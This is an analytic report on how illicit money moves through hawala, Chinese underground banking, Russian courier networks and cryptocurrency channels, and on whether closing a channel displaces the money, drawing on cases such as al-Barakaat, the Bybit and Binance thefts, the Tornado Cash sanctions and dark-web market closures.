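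Brokers need more than this from each other because they lend each other much larger sums. In *Islamic versus Clan Networks*, the political scientist Khalid Medani writes that Somali companies nearly always fill important positions from one clan. A broker who cheats a partner then has to answer to relatives as well as customers. Clan ties help enforce agreements, as contracts and courts do elsewhere, which allowed the system to keep growing after the Somali state collapsed in 1991.

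Hawala doesn't depend on courts, so it is also useful to people who can't take a dispute to one. UNODC's *We don't ask questions* describes brokers holding a migrant's payment to a smuggler until the migrant confirms safe arrival. Brokers provide a similar service for buyers and sellers of drugs.

### Who uses hawala

The most common reason for using hawala is its low cost. Some countries told FATF that brokers charged a quarter to a half of what banks did. In 2004 Dahabshiil's British manager said that sending $100 to Ethiopia cost about £4 with his company and £14 with Western Union. Brokers also serve villages without a bank and migrants without the papers to open an account.

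UNODC's *The Hawala System*, based on interviews with 113 brokers in 2023, describes the use of hawala as overwhelmingly legitimate. This is probably right if we count customers. Over 90% of Dahabshiil's transfers were reportedly below $200. But the brokers UNODC interviewed had handled single transfers of up to $200,000, as much money as a thousand transfers of $200. Nobody knows what share of the total value is criminal. Only eight of the 21 countries FATF asked could attempt to estimate the size of their unregulated hawala sector.

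The brokers often didn't know where the money came from and didn't usually ask. Over half had never refused a transfer, even when they had doubts. Some said they couldn't safely refuse customers connected with organised crime.

### The closure of al-Barakaat

On 7 November 2001 the US Treasury froze the assets of 62 people and organisations linked to al-Barakaat, then the largest Somali remittance company. The White House called the company's owner a friend and supporter of Osama bin Laden. It alleged that the company had moved money for terrorists, skimmed funds from customers' transfers and provided terrorists with internet service and secure telephones. The UN Security Council added the company to its sanctions list later that month, and 105 countries froze the company's assets.

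Roth and colleagues, the 9/11 Commission's staff, reported in 2004 that American investigators had examined al-Barakaat's records in the United Arab Emirates and interviewed its founder, but had found no direct evidence of any real link to terrorism. Medani writes that prosecutors brought only four criminal cases against the company's officials, none for aiding terrorists, and that the United States took the company off its list in August 2006.

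Many Somali families depended on al-Barakaat, which Medani estimates had about 90% of the remittance market in southern and central Somalia. The company also ran the country's main telephone network, which lost its international connections. This loss also affected rival remittance companies, which needed telephones to tell their agents whom to pay.

Medani and Lindley disagree about how much lasting damage the closure did. Medani writes that the crackdown kept more than a billion dollars out of Somalia and, together with drought and a Saudi ban on Somali livestock, led to a humanitarian disaster. Lindley found disruption and hardship, but concluded that other companies took over the business, so most of the direst predictions didn't come true.

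Lindley's account is more convincing. The estimates Lindley collected put all remittances to Somalia at $500 million to $1 billion a year, so a loss of over a billion dollars would mean that almost no money arrived for at least a year. Medani also accepts that rivals filled the gap. The closure still hurt innocent people, especially those whose money the company was holding at the time. Somalia still depends on these transfers, and allAfrica's *The Diaspora Lifeline That Helps Keep Somali Families Afloat* puts them at $1.7 billion in 2023, received by about 40% of households.

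If al-Barakaat had been financing terrorists, closing it would have deprived them of an organisation they knew and trusted. But ordinary customers quickly found another company, which suggests that terrorists could have done the same, unless the authorities knew their names.

### Drug cash and Chinese savings

Chinese underground banking uses the same method on a larger scale. China limits each person to buying $50,000 of foreign currency a year, too little for a family buying a house in California. American drug dealers, meanwhile, have plenty of dollars but can't easily bank them.

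Suppose the dealer from the first section owes a Mexican supplier $300,000. An underground banker takes the dealer's cash in the United States, and a partner in Mexico pays the supplier in pesos. The banker then sells the dollars to the Chinese family for yuan, which the family pays inside China. To turn the yuan back into pesos, the banker can buy Chinese goods and sell them in Mexico. Neither the dealer's cash nor the family's savings crosses a border.

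Chinese customers pay the banker extra for dollars they can't get legally, so the banker can charge the dealer very little. American officials have described fees of 1–2%, far below what older laundering networks charged. These reports are anecdotal, but if they are right, China's currency rules seem to have made laundering much cheaper for American drug dealers. By the calculation in the section on seizures, a dealer who pays 2% instead of 10% keeps $24,000 more of the $300,000.

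In August 2025 FinCEN published an analysis of 137,153 reports that banks and other firms filed from 2020 to 2024 about suspected Chinese laundering networks. The suspicious transactions in those reports totaled about $312 billion, or roughly $62 billion a year.

That figure adds up transactions that a firm found suspicious, whether or not anyone later proved a crime, so it isn't an estimate of how much drug money the networks laundered. Some of the money may be lawful savings whose owners broke only China's currency rules, and the same dollars can be counted more than once as they pass between accounts. The figure also leaves out deals that no bank noticed, so the true total of laundered drug money could be higher or lower. It does show that these networks use American banks heavily. The family buying the house usually has to use a bank, even though the dealer avoids them.

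### Operation Destabilise

British police found a similar exchange between drug gangs and wealthy Russians. In December 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) announced Operation Destabilise, an investigation into two Russian-speaking networks, Smart and TGR. Their couriers collected cash from drug gangs around the country and gave the gangs cryptocurrency of the same value. The networks then had pounds in Britain that they could offer to wealthy Russians who wanted to get around sanctions and spend money there. The networks also served cybercriminals who had taken ransoms in cryptocurrency.

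The brokers could pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens meant to keep the same value as the dollar, so they didn't need a network of relatives in the gangs' home countries.

When the NCA announced the operation, it and its partners had made 84 arrests and seized more than £20 million. By November 2025 the totals were 128 arrests and more than £25 million. One group of couriers had laundered about £12.3 million in 74 days. At that rate, the group would take about five months to launder as much as the whole operation had seized.

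The NCA also reported that a company linked to TGR's alleged leader had bought control of a bank in Kyrgyzstan, which then helped process payments for Russia's war effort. This suggests that owning a bank is still useful to people skilled at moving money outside the banking system.

### Should governments ban hawala or license it?

Of the 33 countries in FATF's 2013 survey, 18 treated hawala as illegal and 15 allowed it if brokers registered or obtained a licence. Eleven of the 17 developed countries allowed it, compared with four of the 16 developing ones. Some developing countries explained that they couldn't supervise it. The split isn't clear-cut, because some countries that treated hawala as illegal allowed the same service under another name.

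A ban gives police a reason to arrest brokers, but the survey found that countries had rarely used their penalties against unlicensed ones. Licensing is meant to make honest brokers visible, so that police can concentrate on the rest. Eight of the ten countries that answered the question thought that legalising hawala had moved business into regulated channels, but most registers listed few brokers. Seven countries gave exact numbers, ranging from four licensed brokers to 26. One other country had over 1,000 registrations, but in a broader category of business.

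The United Arab Emirates is one of the world's main hawala centres. Its central bank (CBUAE) at first offered brokers free registration, promised to keep their details confidential and let applicants go on trading while they waited. Khaleej Times reported 272 applications and 220 registrations, but nobody knew how many brokers the country had, so we can't say what share registered. Under rules issued in 2019, nobody may run a hawala business there without a certificate, according to CBUAE's *Registration and other Requirements*. Brokers must also keep an account at a bank in the country for settling their debts, according to The National's *UAE Central Bank unveils awareness campaign for hawala remittances* (2022). The bank can therefore see some of the money brokers move to settle debts that don't cancel out, but not each customer's transfer.

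Whether brokers register seems to depend heavily on how hard it is to get a licence. Lindley reports that registration was easy in Britain, and that nearly all the Somali companies there were believed to have registered. In Norway, Germany, the Netherlands and France, the requirements made it very difficult for such companies to operate legally, and Lindley expected migrants there to keep sending money by other means. This is the best available evidence that licensing can make brokers visible to the authorities, but it rests on informed opinion, not a count of unregistered brokers.

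A licence doesn't guarantee that a broker will report anything. In UNODC's survey, 43% of brokers said they had a licence, but only 36% said they reported to the authorities. Licensed brokers did ask customers for identity documents, while unlicensed ones accepted a name and telephone number. In places that required a licence, 25% of brokers admitted to having none and another 31% wouldn't answer. Brokers willing to talk to UN researchers are probably more law-abiding than average, so actual compliance may be lower.

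Reporting can still expose a dishonest broker, because the authorities can compare the broker's reports with the bank's. FATF describes an Australian remittance dealer who reported A$48 million in cash deposits over ten months, while the dealer's banks reported A$92 million. Police arrested two people and restrained A$1.2 million, little more than 1% of what had gone through the accounts.

Governments can also try to compete with hawala. In April 2009 Pakistan launched a scheme to make sending money through banks faster and cheaper, and FATF presents it as a possible model. Recorded remittances grew by about 16% a year over the next four years, from $7.8 billion in the financial year ending in June 2009 to $13.9 billion, but they had grown by about 17% a year in the four years before the scheme. The scheme may have kept that growth going, but the figures don't show that it drew customers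 away from hawala.

Every transfer also has a broker at the other end, often in a country with different rules. Only eight of 21 countries required their money transmitters to deal solely with licensed partners abroad. In early 2007, after an investigation involving Britain, Italy and the United States, police in Dubai arrested a major launderer who served criminals in several countries. They released the suspect soon afterwards, and the business moved to India.

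## Does cryptocurrency let money escape the controls?

Cryptocurrency lets people hold and send money without a bank, so it escapes many of the controls described so far. But most users eventually need a company that can refuse to serve them. North Korean hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency and kept much of it. When they robbed the exchange Binance in October 2026, though, others froze about 42% of what they took. By comparison, Europol estimated that European authorities freeze 2.2% of criminal proceeds.

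### What a wallet changes

A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers. It records how much each address holds, and anyone with an address's secret key can spend its balance. With a self-custody wallet, users hold the key themselves rather than relying on a company. They can create a wallet without showing a passport, and the network doesn't check whether the holder is a drug dealer, a government or an AI agent.

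Suppose the dealer from the first section hands a broker the $300,000 in small notes and receives stablecoins in a self-custody wallet. No bank will check the dealer's identity, monitor the payments or screen names against a sanctions list. But anyone can look up the wallet's address and see every payment in and out of it, which is more than a bank can see of the payments of another bank's customers.

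The dealer also has to spend the money. Someone selling a house will usually want dollars, so the dealer needs either another broker or an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Exchanges in most countries have to do KYC checks, and they can refuse money from an address that investigators have linked to a crime.

Several tools make the trail harder to follow. A mixer pools many people's tokens and pays them out to new addresses, so an observer can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another. Decentralised finance (DeFi) services, such as trading and lending, run as programs on a blockchain, usually without a company handling the customer's money.

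### The theft from Bybit

In February 2025 hackers stole about 500,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from the exchange Bybit. The ether was worth roughly $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. According to *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the eleven-country Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the hackers had broken into a supplier of wallet software and changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens. The staff thought they were approving a routine transfer.

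The thieves had converted 83% of the ether into bitcoin and spread it over almost 7,000 wallets by 4 March, less than two weeks after the theft, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. The table shows three updates from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, on where the money was. ForkLog reported the first two, and the third comes from The Defiant's *Bybit CEO Updates on $1.4 Billion Hack by North Korea's Lazarus Group*.

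| Update | Traceable | Lost from view | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March 2025 | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| April 2025 | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

The share of stolen funds that investigators could not trace fell and then rose. They probably worked out some of the early transfers, then lost track of others as the thieves made more use of mixers. The figures come from Bybit, the victim, which had reason to show that it had the problem under control.

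Even so, tracing did little to get the money back. In April investigators could still follow about $18 for every dollar anyone had frozen. They could watch bitcoin move between addresses, but bitcoin has no issuer they could ask to freeze it. The FBI published the thieves' addresses and asked exchanges, bridges and other services to block them. This helps only if the thieves use a service that cooperates, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korean hackers look for services that can't or won't freeze funds.

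An editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, later reported that North Korea had turned all the stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. That can't be quite right unless somebody released the frozen 4%, but it suggests that North Korea cashed out most of the traceable money too.

### Turning tokens into cash

North Korea can't fund a weapons programme with bitcoin alone, because most suppliers want ordinary money. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, its hackers usually start by converting what they stole into tokens that are hard to freeze. They then use mixers and bridges, and often leave the money in self-custody wallets for a while. Near the end they switch to stablecoins and send them to brokers, typically in China, who pay out ordinary currency and keep a cut. This is the underground banking described in the previous section, except that the brokers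 take in stolen cryptocurrency instead of drug dealers' cash.

So most of the money reaches a chokepoint. The monitoring team found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from thefts and from its IT workers abroad. The team's member governments gave China the names of several brokers, in some cases with bank account details, but China didn't indicate that it had acted on the information. American pressure has made banks drop North Korea before, but a broker who uses an account in their own name is harder for a bank to recognise.

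North Korea can also avoid cash. The team found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins in deals involving military equipment and copper, which is used in munitions. The seller then has to find a way to spend the stablecoins.

Less experienced thieves can get stuck much earlier. In March 2024 a developer, probably one of North Korea's IT workers, stole $62.5 million in ether from the online game Munchables. The game ran on a small blockchain called Blast, and the money had to leave it through a bridge. Independent bridges would move only 3 ether at a time, so moving it all would have taken about 5,800 transfers. Blast's own bridge had no such limit but took 14 days. The thieves cashed out $6,220 and gave almost everything else back the next day, after talking to Blast's creator.

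Those limits fit the earlier finding about chokepoints, even though nobody designed them to control crime, because the thieves had few ways to get the money out and all of them were slow.

### Forty minutes at Binance

The issuer of a stablecoin can usually freeze it. The tokens are entries in a program on a blockchain, and the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block any address. The holder of a blocked address still has the secret key, but can't transfer the tokens or redeem them for dollars. *StableAML* (2026), a study of how to detect laundering in stablecoins, cites evidence that Tether has frozen over $4 billion of its tokens this way and Circle more than $1 billion.

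The biggest test of the controls came on 29 October 2026, when hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI and two blockchain analysis firms, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, attributed the theft to North Korea, which routinely denies such accusations.

Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), drawing on TRM's analysis, reports that Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft and that Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Tether's largest previous freeze had been $182 million, in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). Tether kept finding more of the stolen money and had frozen nearly $1.57 billion by the next day, according to The Korea Times' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's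 biggest* (2026).

Stablecoin issuers and the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze nearly $2.7 billion in all, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The council's members can intervene in an emergency. Early press reports that half the money had been stopped therefore slightly overstated the share. The thieves still had $2.4 billion in assets with no issuer to freeze them, mostly ether and bitcoin. The remaining $1.3 billion or so is in neither total.

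The Bybit thieves stole ether, and less than 4% of it had been frozen two months later. A large part of the Binance haul was in stablecoins, which probably explains most of the difference in how much the thieves kept. This suggests that future thieves could keep more by exchanging stablecoins for something else, since 37 minutes is long enough to exchange a lot of them.

By 12 November, the FBI had seized or restrained more than $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency stolen from Binance, according to ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). Freezing the money doesn't return it to Binance. In *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced on 23 November that it was taking steps to forfeit over $1.1 billion. That was quick compared with Europe, where confiscation usually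 takes years.

We shouldn't expect similar results for most criminal money. Binance noticed the theft at once and could tell the issuers exactly which addresses held the money, but nobody gives issuers that information about a drug sale. Giving private companies this power also has a drawback. An issuer can freeze tokens without waiting for a court, so someone whose tokens it freezes by mistake has to persuade the company to release them.

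### How much has North Korea stolen?

TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion stolen in 100 thefts since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) puts the Binance theft alone at 22% of North Korea's GDP in 2025. Based on the same GDP figure, the $2.4 billion that nobody could freeze is worth about 8% of GDP, and it is almost a hundred times the $25 million that Macau froze at Banco Delta Asia.

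These totals depend heavily on a few big thefts. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of TRM's $12.8 billion total. Without the Binance theft, North Korea's total for 2026 through the end of October would be about $1 billion, well below the previous year's total. TRM attributes 85% of the value of all cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea, but that share would fall to about 44% without the Binance theft.

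Estimates also differ because analysts have to decide who was responsible for each theft. Chainalysis puts North Korea's share for 2026 at nearly 89%. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counted only thefts it could attribute with high certainty, so its figures of $1.19 billion for 2024 and $1.65 billion for the first nine months of 2025 are minimums. According to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026), the US State Department added $400 million for the following three months, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion. TRM and Chainalysis sell tracing services, so they benefit if people think the problem is large, but their figures aren't far apart.

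How much North Korea gets to spend is less certain, because none of these totals subtracts what it loses to freezes, brokers' cuts, fees and falls in the price of its holdings.

Theft is the easiest cryptocurrency crime to measure, because the victim usually knows how much is missing. For other crimes, analysts can count only the money linked to addresses they have identified as criminal. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026) cites estimates that by 2025 criminals had laundered more than $21.8 billion by moving it between blockchains, and that about $655 million in illicit funds entered mixers in 2025. The study also says that existing tracing methods either can't detect illicit money entering a bridge (a service that transfers assets between blockchains) or recognise only bridges they already have data on, so the true figures could be a good deal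 higher.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that runs on Ethereum and several other blockchains with no company in charge. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool. Later the user proves that they know a secret created for the deposit, and the program pays 1 ether to a new address. If 1,000 people have each made one deposit, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing who is withdrawing.

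People have honest reasons to want this privacy, because anyone who learns a person's address can see all the payments made from it. But North Korean hackers also used Tornado Cash after stealing over $600 million from the Ronin network in 2022. On 8 August that year, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. The Treasury had never before sanctioned a program of this kind. Tornado Cash's developers had given up the power to change the program in 2020, so nobody could switch it off.

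In November 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers in sanctioning Tornado Cash, because code that nobody can own or control isn't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The program stayed the same throughout, so researchers could see what happened when sanctions began and ended.

Its use fell sharply at first. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that 230 users withdrew 48,900 ether on the day of the listing, and that daily deposits then fell by about 83%. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) covered a longer period and found that weekly transactions on Ethereum fell by 72%. Deposits averaged 1,184 a week before the listing and 307 a week from then until the end of 2023.

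Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, report a fall of over 90% within a month on Ethereum and two other blockchains. They put the average on Ethereum before the fall at more than 3,800 deposits a week, which would have added up to about half a million by August 2022. But their table shows only about 200,000 deposits from the launch to June 2025 in the pools they list. The 3,800 figure probably describes busy weeks, so Brownworth and colleagues' 72% is the safer estimate of the lasting effect on Ethereum.

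The studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools lost more than two thirds of their value within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest came to hold more than before the sanctions. The largest pool held most of the money, which explains part of the disagreement. The choice of baseline may explain more of it, since an average that starts in 2020 includes the months when Tornado Cash was new and nearly empty.

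Use of the mixer recovered little or not at all after the listing ended. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a limited recovery in their abstract, but their detailed results show none by June 2025. They suggest that new users stayed away because of the mixer's reputation and because it offers less privacy when fewer people use it.

#### Who stopped using it?

The sanctions on Tornado Cash worked mainly through the companies around it. Its main websites went offline, some exchanges blocked money that had passed through it, and popular wallets showed warnings or cut off access. A determined user could still reach the program directly. In an update published the day before the delisting, Bybit's chief executive named Tornado Cash among the mixers the thieves were using, ForkLog reported. So the sanctions put off many ordinary users but didn't stop North Korea from using it.

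They may still have made the mixer less useful to North Korea, because a thief with a lot of money needs many other people's deposits to hide among. Suppose a thief makes 100 deposits in a pool where other people have made 900. The thief then accounts for 10% of withdrawals. If the others' deposits fall by 74%, as deposits did on Ethereum, that share rises to about 30%, and investigators have far fewer false leads.

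We can't tell how much illicit money the sanctions stopped, because Cristodaro and colleagues couldn't see where former users went. Some may have stopped using mixers, and others may have switched to a different one.

#### The operators who could have refused

Ethereum has potential chokepoints of its own. Specialised firms called builders assemble most transactions into blocks, and operators called proposers choose which block to add to the ledger. Twelve builders produced about 79% of blocks in Brownworth and colleagues' data. If all the builders and proposers had refused to handle Tornado Cash transactions, nobody could have used it on Ethereum.

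Some large block builders started refusing Tornado Cash transactions after a court sided with the Treasury in August 2023. Two builders then produced over half of the blocks that contained such transactions. The mixer kept working, because a user needs only one willing builder and can wait for its next block. An earlier study found that the sanctions delayed Tornado Cash transactions by only seconds.

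Proposers who kept accepting Tornado Cash transactions don't seem to have done so for the money. Durfee and Lee report in *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) that blocks containing these transactions paid proposers 15–23% less than other blocks. The two largest proposers, with about 40% of blocks between them, accepted such blocks anyway. Durfee and Lee conclude that these proposers value a network that doesn't exclude anyone. Threatening proposers' revenue may therefore be less effective than it was against banks that did business with North Korea, though fear of prosecution could still change their minds.

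### Tokens that nobody can freeze

Freezing works well enough to give criminals good reason to avoid tokens whose issuers cooperate. In July 2026 the FATF warned of criminal tokens designed to resist freezing. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, North Korean launderers already hold some of their money in a stablecoin that no company controls, and keep Tether's tokens only for short periods.

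A token issued by criminals has weaknesses. If real dollars back it, somebody has to keep them in a bank, where a government can freeze them. If nothing backs it, users have to trust criminals to honour it. The token is also of little use to a dealer until a broker or a house seller accepts it. But even if it has few users, criminals can use it to move money between themselves and switch to another token when they want to cash out. This is easier with exchanges that ignore sanctions, such as the successors to Garantex, a Russian exchange that police shut down in 2025.

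The main international rule for tracing payments between cryptocurrency companies is the "travel rule". It requires a company sending tokens for a customer to pass on details of the sender and recipient, as banks do with wire transfers. According to the FATF's 2026 figures, 83% of the jurisdictions it surveyed have passed the rule into law, but practice can lag far behind legislation, as Belgium's grades showed. The rule also can't identify two people who pay each other directly from self-custody wallets, because no company collects their names.

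Regulation of DeFi is further behind, and about 93% of jurisdictions had not applied the FATF's standards to it. The FATF expects anyone who controls a DeFi service to meet the same obligations as an exchange, so governments first have to find out whether anyone does. Arbitrum, for example, had a council that could freeze some of the money stolen from Binance, whereas Tornado Cash's developers couldn't have frozen stolen coins in its pools even under a court order.

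## Where does illicit money go when one channel is closed?

Most illicit money usually moves to another channel, sometimes within days. But some of it often stops moving, and the rest may cost more to move, so closing a channel can weaken criminals even if they find a replacement.

Displacement occurs when the authorities block one channel, place or method and illicit activity moves to another. It is full if all the activity moves and partial if only some does.

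Suppose police shut down a network of brokers that moved $100 million a year for drug gangs and charged 3%. The gangs find other brokers for $80 million of it, but these charge 8%. The closure has stopped $20 million a year and added $4 million (5% of $80 million) to the cost of moving the rest. The table shows how these numbers change with the share displaced to other brokers, if the new brokers always charge 8%.

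| Displacement | Money that moves elsewhere | Money stopped | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $0 |
| Partial (80%) | $80 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| Full | $100 million | $0 | $5 million |

The "stopped" $20 million may be cash that the gangs have but can't use where they need it, or they may have sold fewer drugs and never earned it. Police haven't necessarily seized it.

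Both numbers matter because the amount of money moving doesn't show the added cost, which hurts the gangs even when displacement is full. The $20 million is also easy to miss, because investigators can find money that has moved but not transfers that never happened. If they catch the gangs' couriers working for a new broker, they have good evidence that some of the money was displaced, but no evidence that all of it was. Police are more likely to make the opposite mistake and claim the whole $100 million as a success.

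### Does ordinary crime move?

Making crime harder to commit in one place does not usually move it elsewhere. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2017) reviewed 102 evaluations of practical measures against crime, such as better locks and street lighting. It found that crime had moved in 26% of 574 observations. About as often, crime also fell in nearby places that nobody had targeted. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction in the targeted place.

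The 26% is the share of observations that showed any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Crime may also have moved beyond the areas the evaluators checked, but *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, found that displacement was uncommon there too.

These reviews are a good reason not to assume that all illicit money moves to other channels when one is closed. But they are a poor guide to how much of it does, because a bank customer can send a deposit abroad from home more easily than a burglar can learn a new neighbourhood.

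### Deposits in tax havens

The best measurement of illicit money moving between channels comes from tax evasion. In April 2009 the G20 countries threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year.

*The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) uses confidential data on how much the residents of each country held in the banks of 13 tax havens between late 2003 and mid-2011. With these data, Johannesen and Zucman could check whether French deposits in Switzerland fell after the two countries signed a treaty, and whether French deposits in other havens rose.

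A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%, compared with pairs of countries that had not signed one. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, showed no such effect, so a general slump in the havens that signed is unlikely to explain the fall. The money went to havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country, where each additional treaty signed elsewhere raised deposits by 1.2%. Deposits fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the international standard, and rose by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two. Total deposits in all the havens with data stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

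We can use these results to estimate a rough displacement rate. Suppose French residents hold $100 million in havens, $10 million of it in Switzerland, when France and Switzerland sign a treaty. Swiss deposits fall by $1.1–1.4 million (11–14%, depending on which of the study's estimates we use). Deposits in other havens grow by about $1.1 million (1.2% of $90 million), so about 80–100% of the money that leaves Switzerland goes to other havens. The margin of error is wide because the estimated growth in other havens is only borderline statistically significant.

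Most tax evaders seem to have left their money where it was. If they owned about half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assumed, an 11% fall in total deposits means they moved about 22% of theirs. The treaties weren't much of a threat to them, since a government could ask only about a particular person it already had reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under all its tax treaties from 2006 to 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

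### Drug money in Colombia

Displacement is harder to measure when researchers can't see the other channels money could move through. In July 2008 Colombia told its banks to set up systems for detecting laundered money, and enforcement became much stricter in early 2010. *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, compared bank deposits in municipalities where the authorities had seized a lot of cocaine with deposits elsewhere. Where exposure to the drug trade was one standard deviation higher, annual deposit growth fell by an extra 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 9.5%.

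The money probably didn't just move to Colombian banks in other towns. If it had, some of it should still have gone on to foreign financial centres, as laundered money often does. But Colombians' claims on five places with a high risk of laundering, including Jersey and Luxembourg, fell by about 37% relative to claims on lower-risk countries.

But this test can't detect money that left the banking system. The researchers suggest that launderers may have turned to illegal gold mining. Colombian auditors reported that 63% of the mining sector operated illegally in 2011, up from 36% a decade earlier, though much of that rise could have happened before the crackdown. The effect on deposit growth disappeared after one or two years, although deposits may have stayed below the level they would otherwise have reached.

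### Drug markets on the dark web

Dark-web markets are websites that sell drugs and other illegal goods, and customers can reach them only with anonymising software. They work much like eBay, with customer reviews, but customers pay in cryptocurrency. Researchers can therefore follow both the sellers and the money.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) studied 24 closures of dark-web markets between 2011 and 2019. Police raided nine of the markets, the administrators of 12 ran off with their users' money, and three closed voluntarily. Total trade on dark-web markets recovered in an average of nine days. Five days after a closure, 85% of the users who would normally have returned were active on another market.

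Users who moved to another market had a median trading volume of about $3,900, ten times that of users who didn't move, so the number of users who left overstates how much trade stopped. However, a quick recovery doesn't prove that all the trade moved, because the markets were growing for most of this period and might have grown more without the closures.

*Crime displacement in digital drug markets* (Ladegaard, 2019) examined the December 2014 arrest of a leading Dutch seller of MDMA (ecstasy), who had been earning about $11,800 a week on the online market Agora. The weekly income of 18 established Dutch rivals then rose by about $7,000 in total, which replaced 59% of the lost sales. Police kept the arrest secret for months, so it probably didn't scare the rivals' customers away. Other things also affected sales, but this looks like a clear case of partial displacement.

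When whole online drug markets closed, many sellers continued on other markets, but the total number of sellers still fell. In November 2014, a police operation called Onymous cut the number of open markets from 19 to 12. The count took about six months to recover. Of 672 sellers on Silk Road 2, the main target, 357 continued on Agora and 298 on Evolution, and some may have used both. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, which covered 39 markets, found that the number of sellers fell by 627 after Onymous and by 910 after Evolution closed.

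#### A market run by the police

In 2017 police tried to exploit displacement. The FBI shut down AlphaBay, the largest market, on 5 July without announcing it. Many users fled to a smaller market, Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. They ran Hansa for 27 days, turned off the encryption of private messages to collect users' details, and then closed it and revealed the operation.

*Lost in the Dream* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) traced the 220 sellers who joined the forum of Dream Market, the next big darknet market, in July and August 2017, when police shut down AlphaBay and Hansa. About half came from AlphaBay alone, 2% came from Hansa alone, and 8% had used both. The other 40% had no track record. Some were probably beginners, but others may have been experienced sellers who gave up their usernames and customer reviews because they feared the police had identified them.

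Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, which may explain part of the difference. But if many sellers did start again, they lost their reputations, which are an anonymous seller's main asset.

Sellers normally keep their reputations when a market closes, because they can prove who they are on a new one by signing a message with the same secret key they used on the old one. In June 2025, police closed Archetyp, a market with over half a million users. Fares found in *An archetypal drug market* that Archetyp's sellers were back on forums within hours, proving their identities and reassuring customers. Many moved to Abacus, a market that vanished within weeks, probably with its users' money.

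A market's operators find it much harder to regain trust. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* (Waldner and Moeller, 2024) examined 83 Swedish sellers after the market Flugsvamp 3.0 shut down. The sellers rejected its successor, Flugsvamp 4.0, and moved to Archetyp. So closing a market can ruin its operators without doing much lasting harm to the drug trade.

### Garantex, Grinex and a rouble token

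Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, served ransomware gangs and people evading sanctions. The United States sanctioned it in 2022, but it stayed open until March 2025, when American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers. Tether also froze tokens in Garantex's wallets.

A new exchange called Grinex soon took over Garantex's customers. The US Treasury sanctioned Grinex that August and said that customers had used A7A5, a token tied to the rouble, to recover money they had lost in the seizure. This probably helped them trust the new exchange. It also moved them to a token that Tether cannot freeze.

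According to AMLP Forum's *FATF reports progress in strengthening global defences against money laundering*, Britain has since issued a nationwide alert about A7, the network behind the token, and A7 claims to have moved more than $86 billion. A7 has good reason to exaggerate, because it sells ways around sanctions. Even if the figure is accurate, much of the money may have been payments for Russian trade that never went through Garantex, so it doesn't show how much of Garantex's business survived.

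### Scam compounds

Scam compounds are guarded sites, many in South-East Asia, where workers defraud people online. Criminals have trafficked many of the workers and force them to take part. Cambodia says it has sealed nearly 200 compounds, arrested 173 senior figures and deported about 11,000 workers (AMLP Forum, *Cambodia shuts down nearly 200 online scam centres*).

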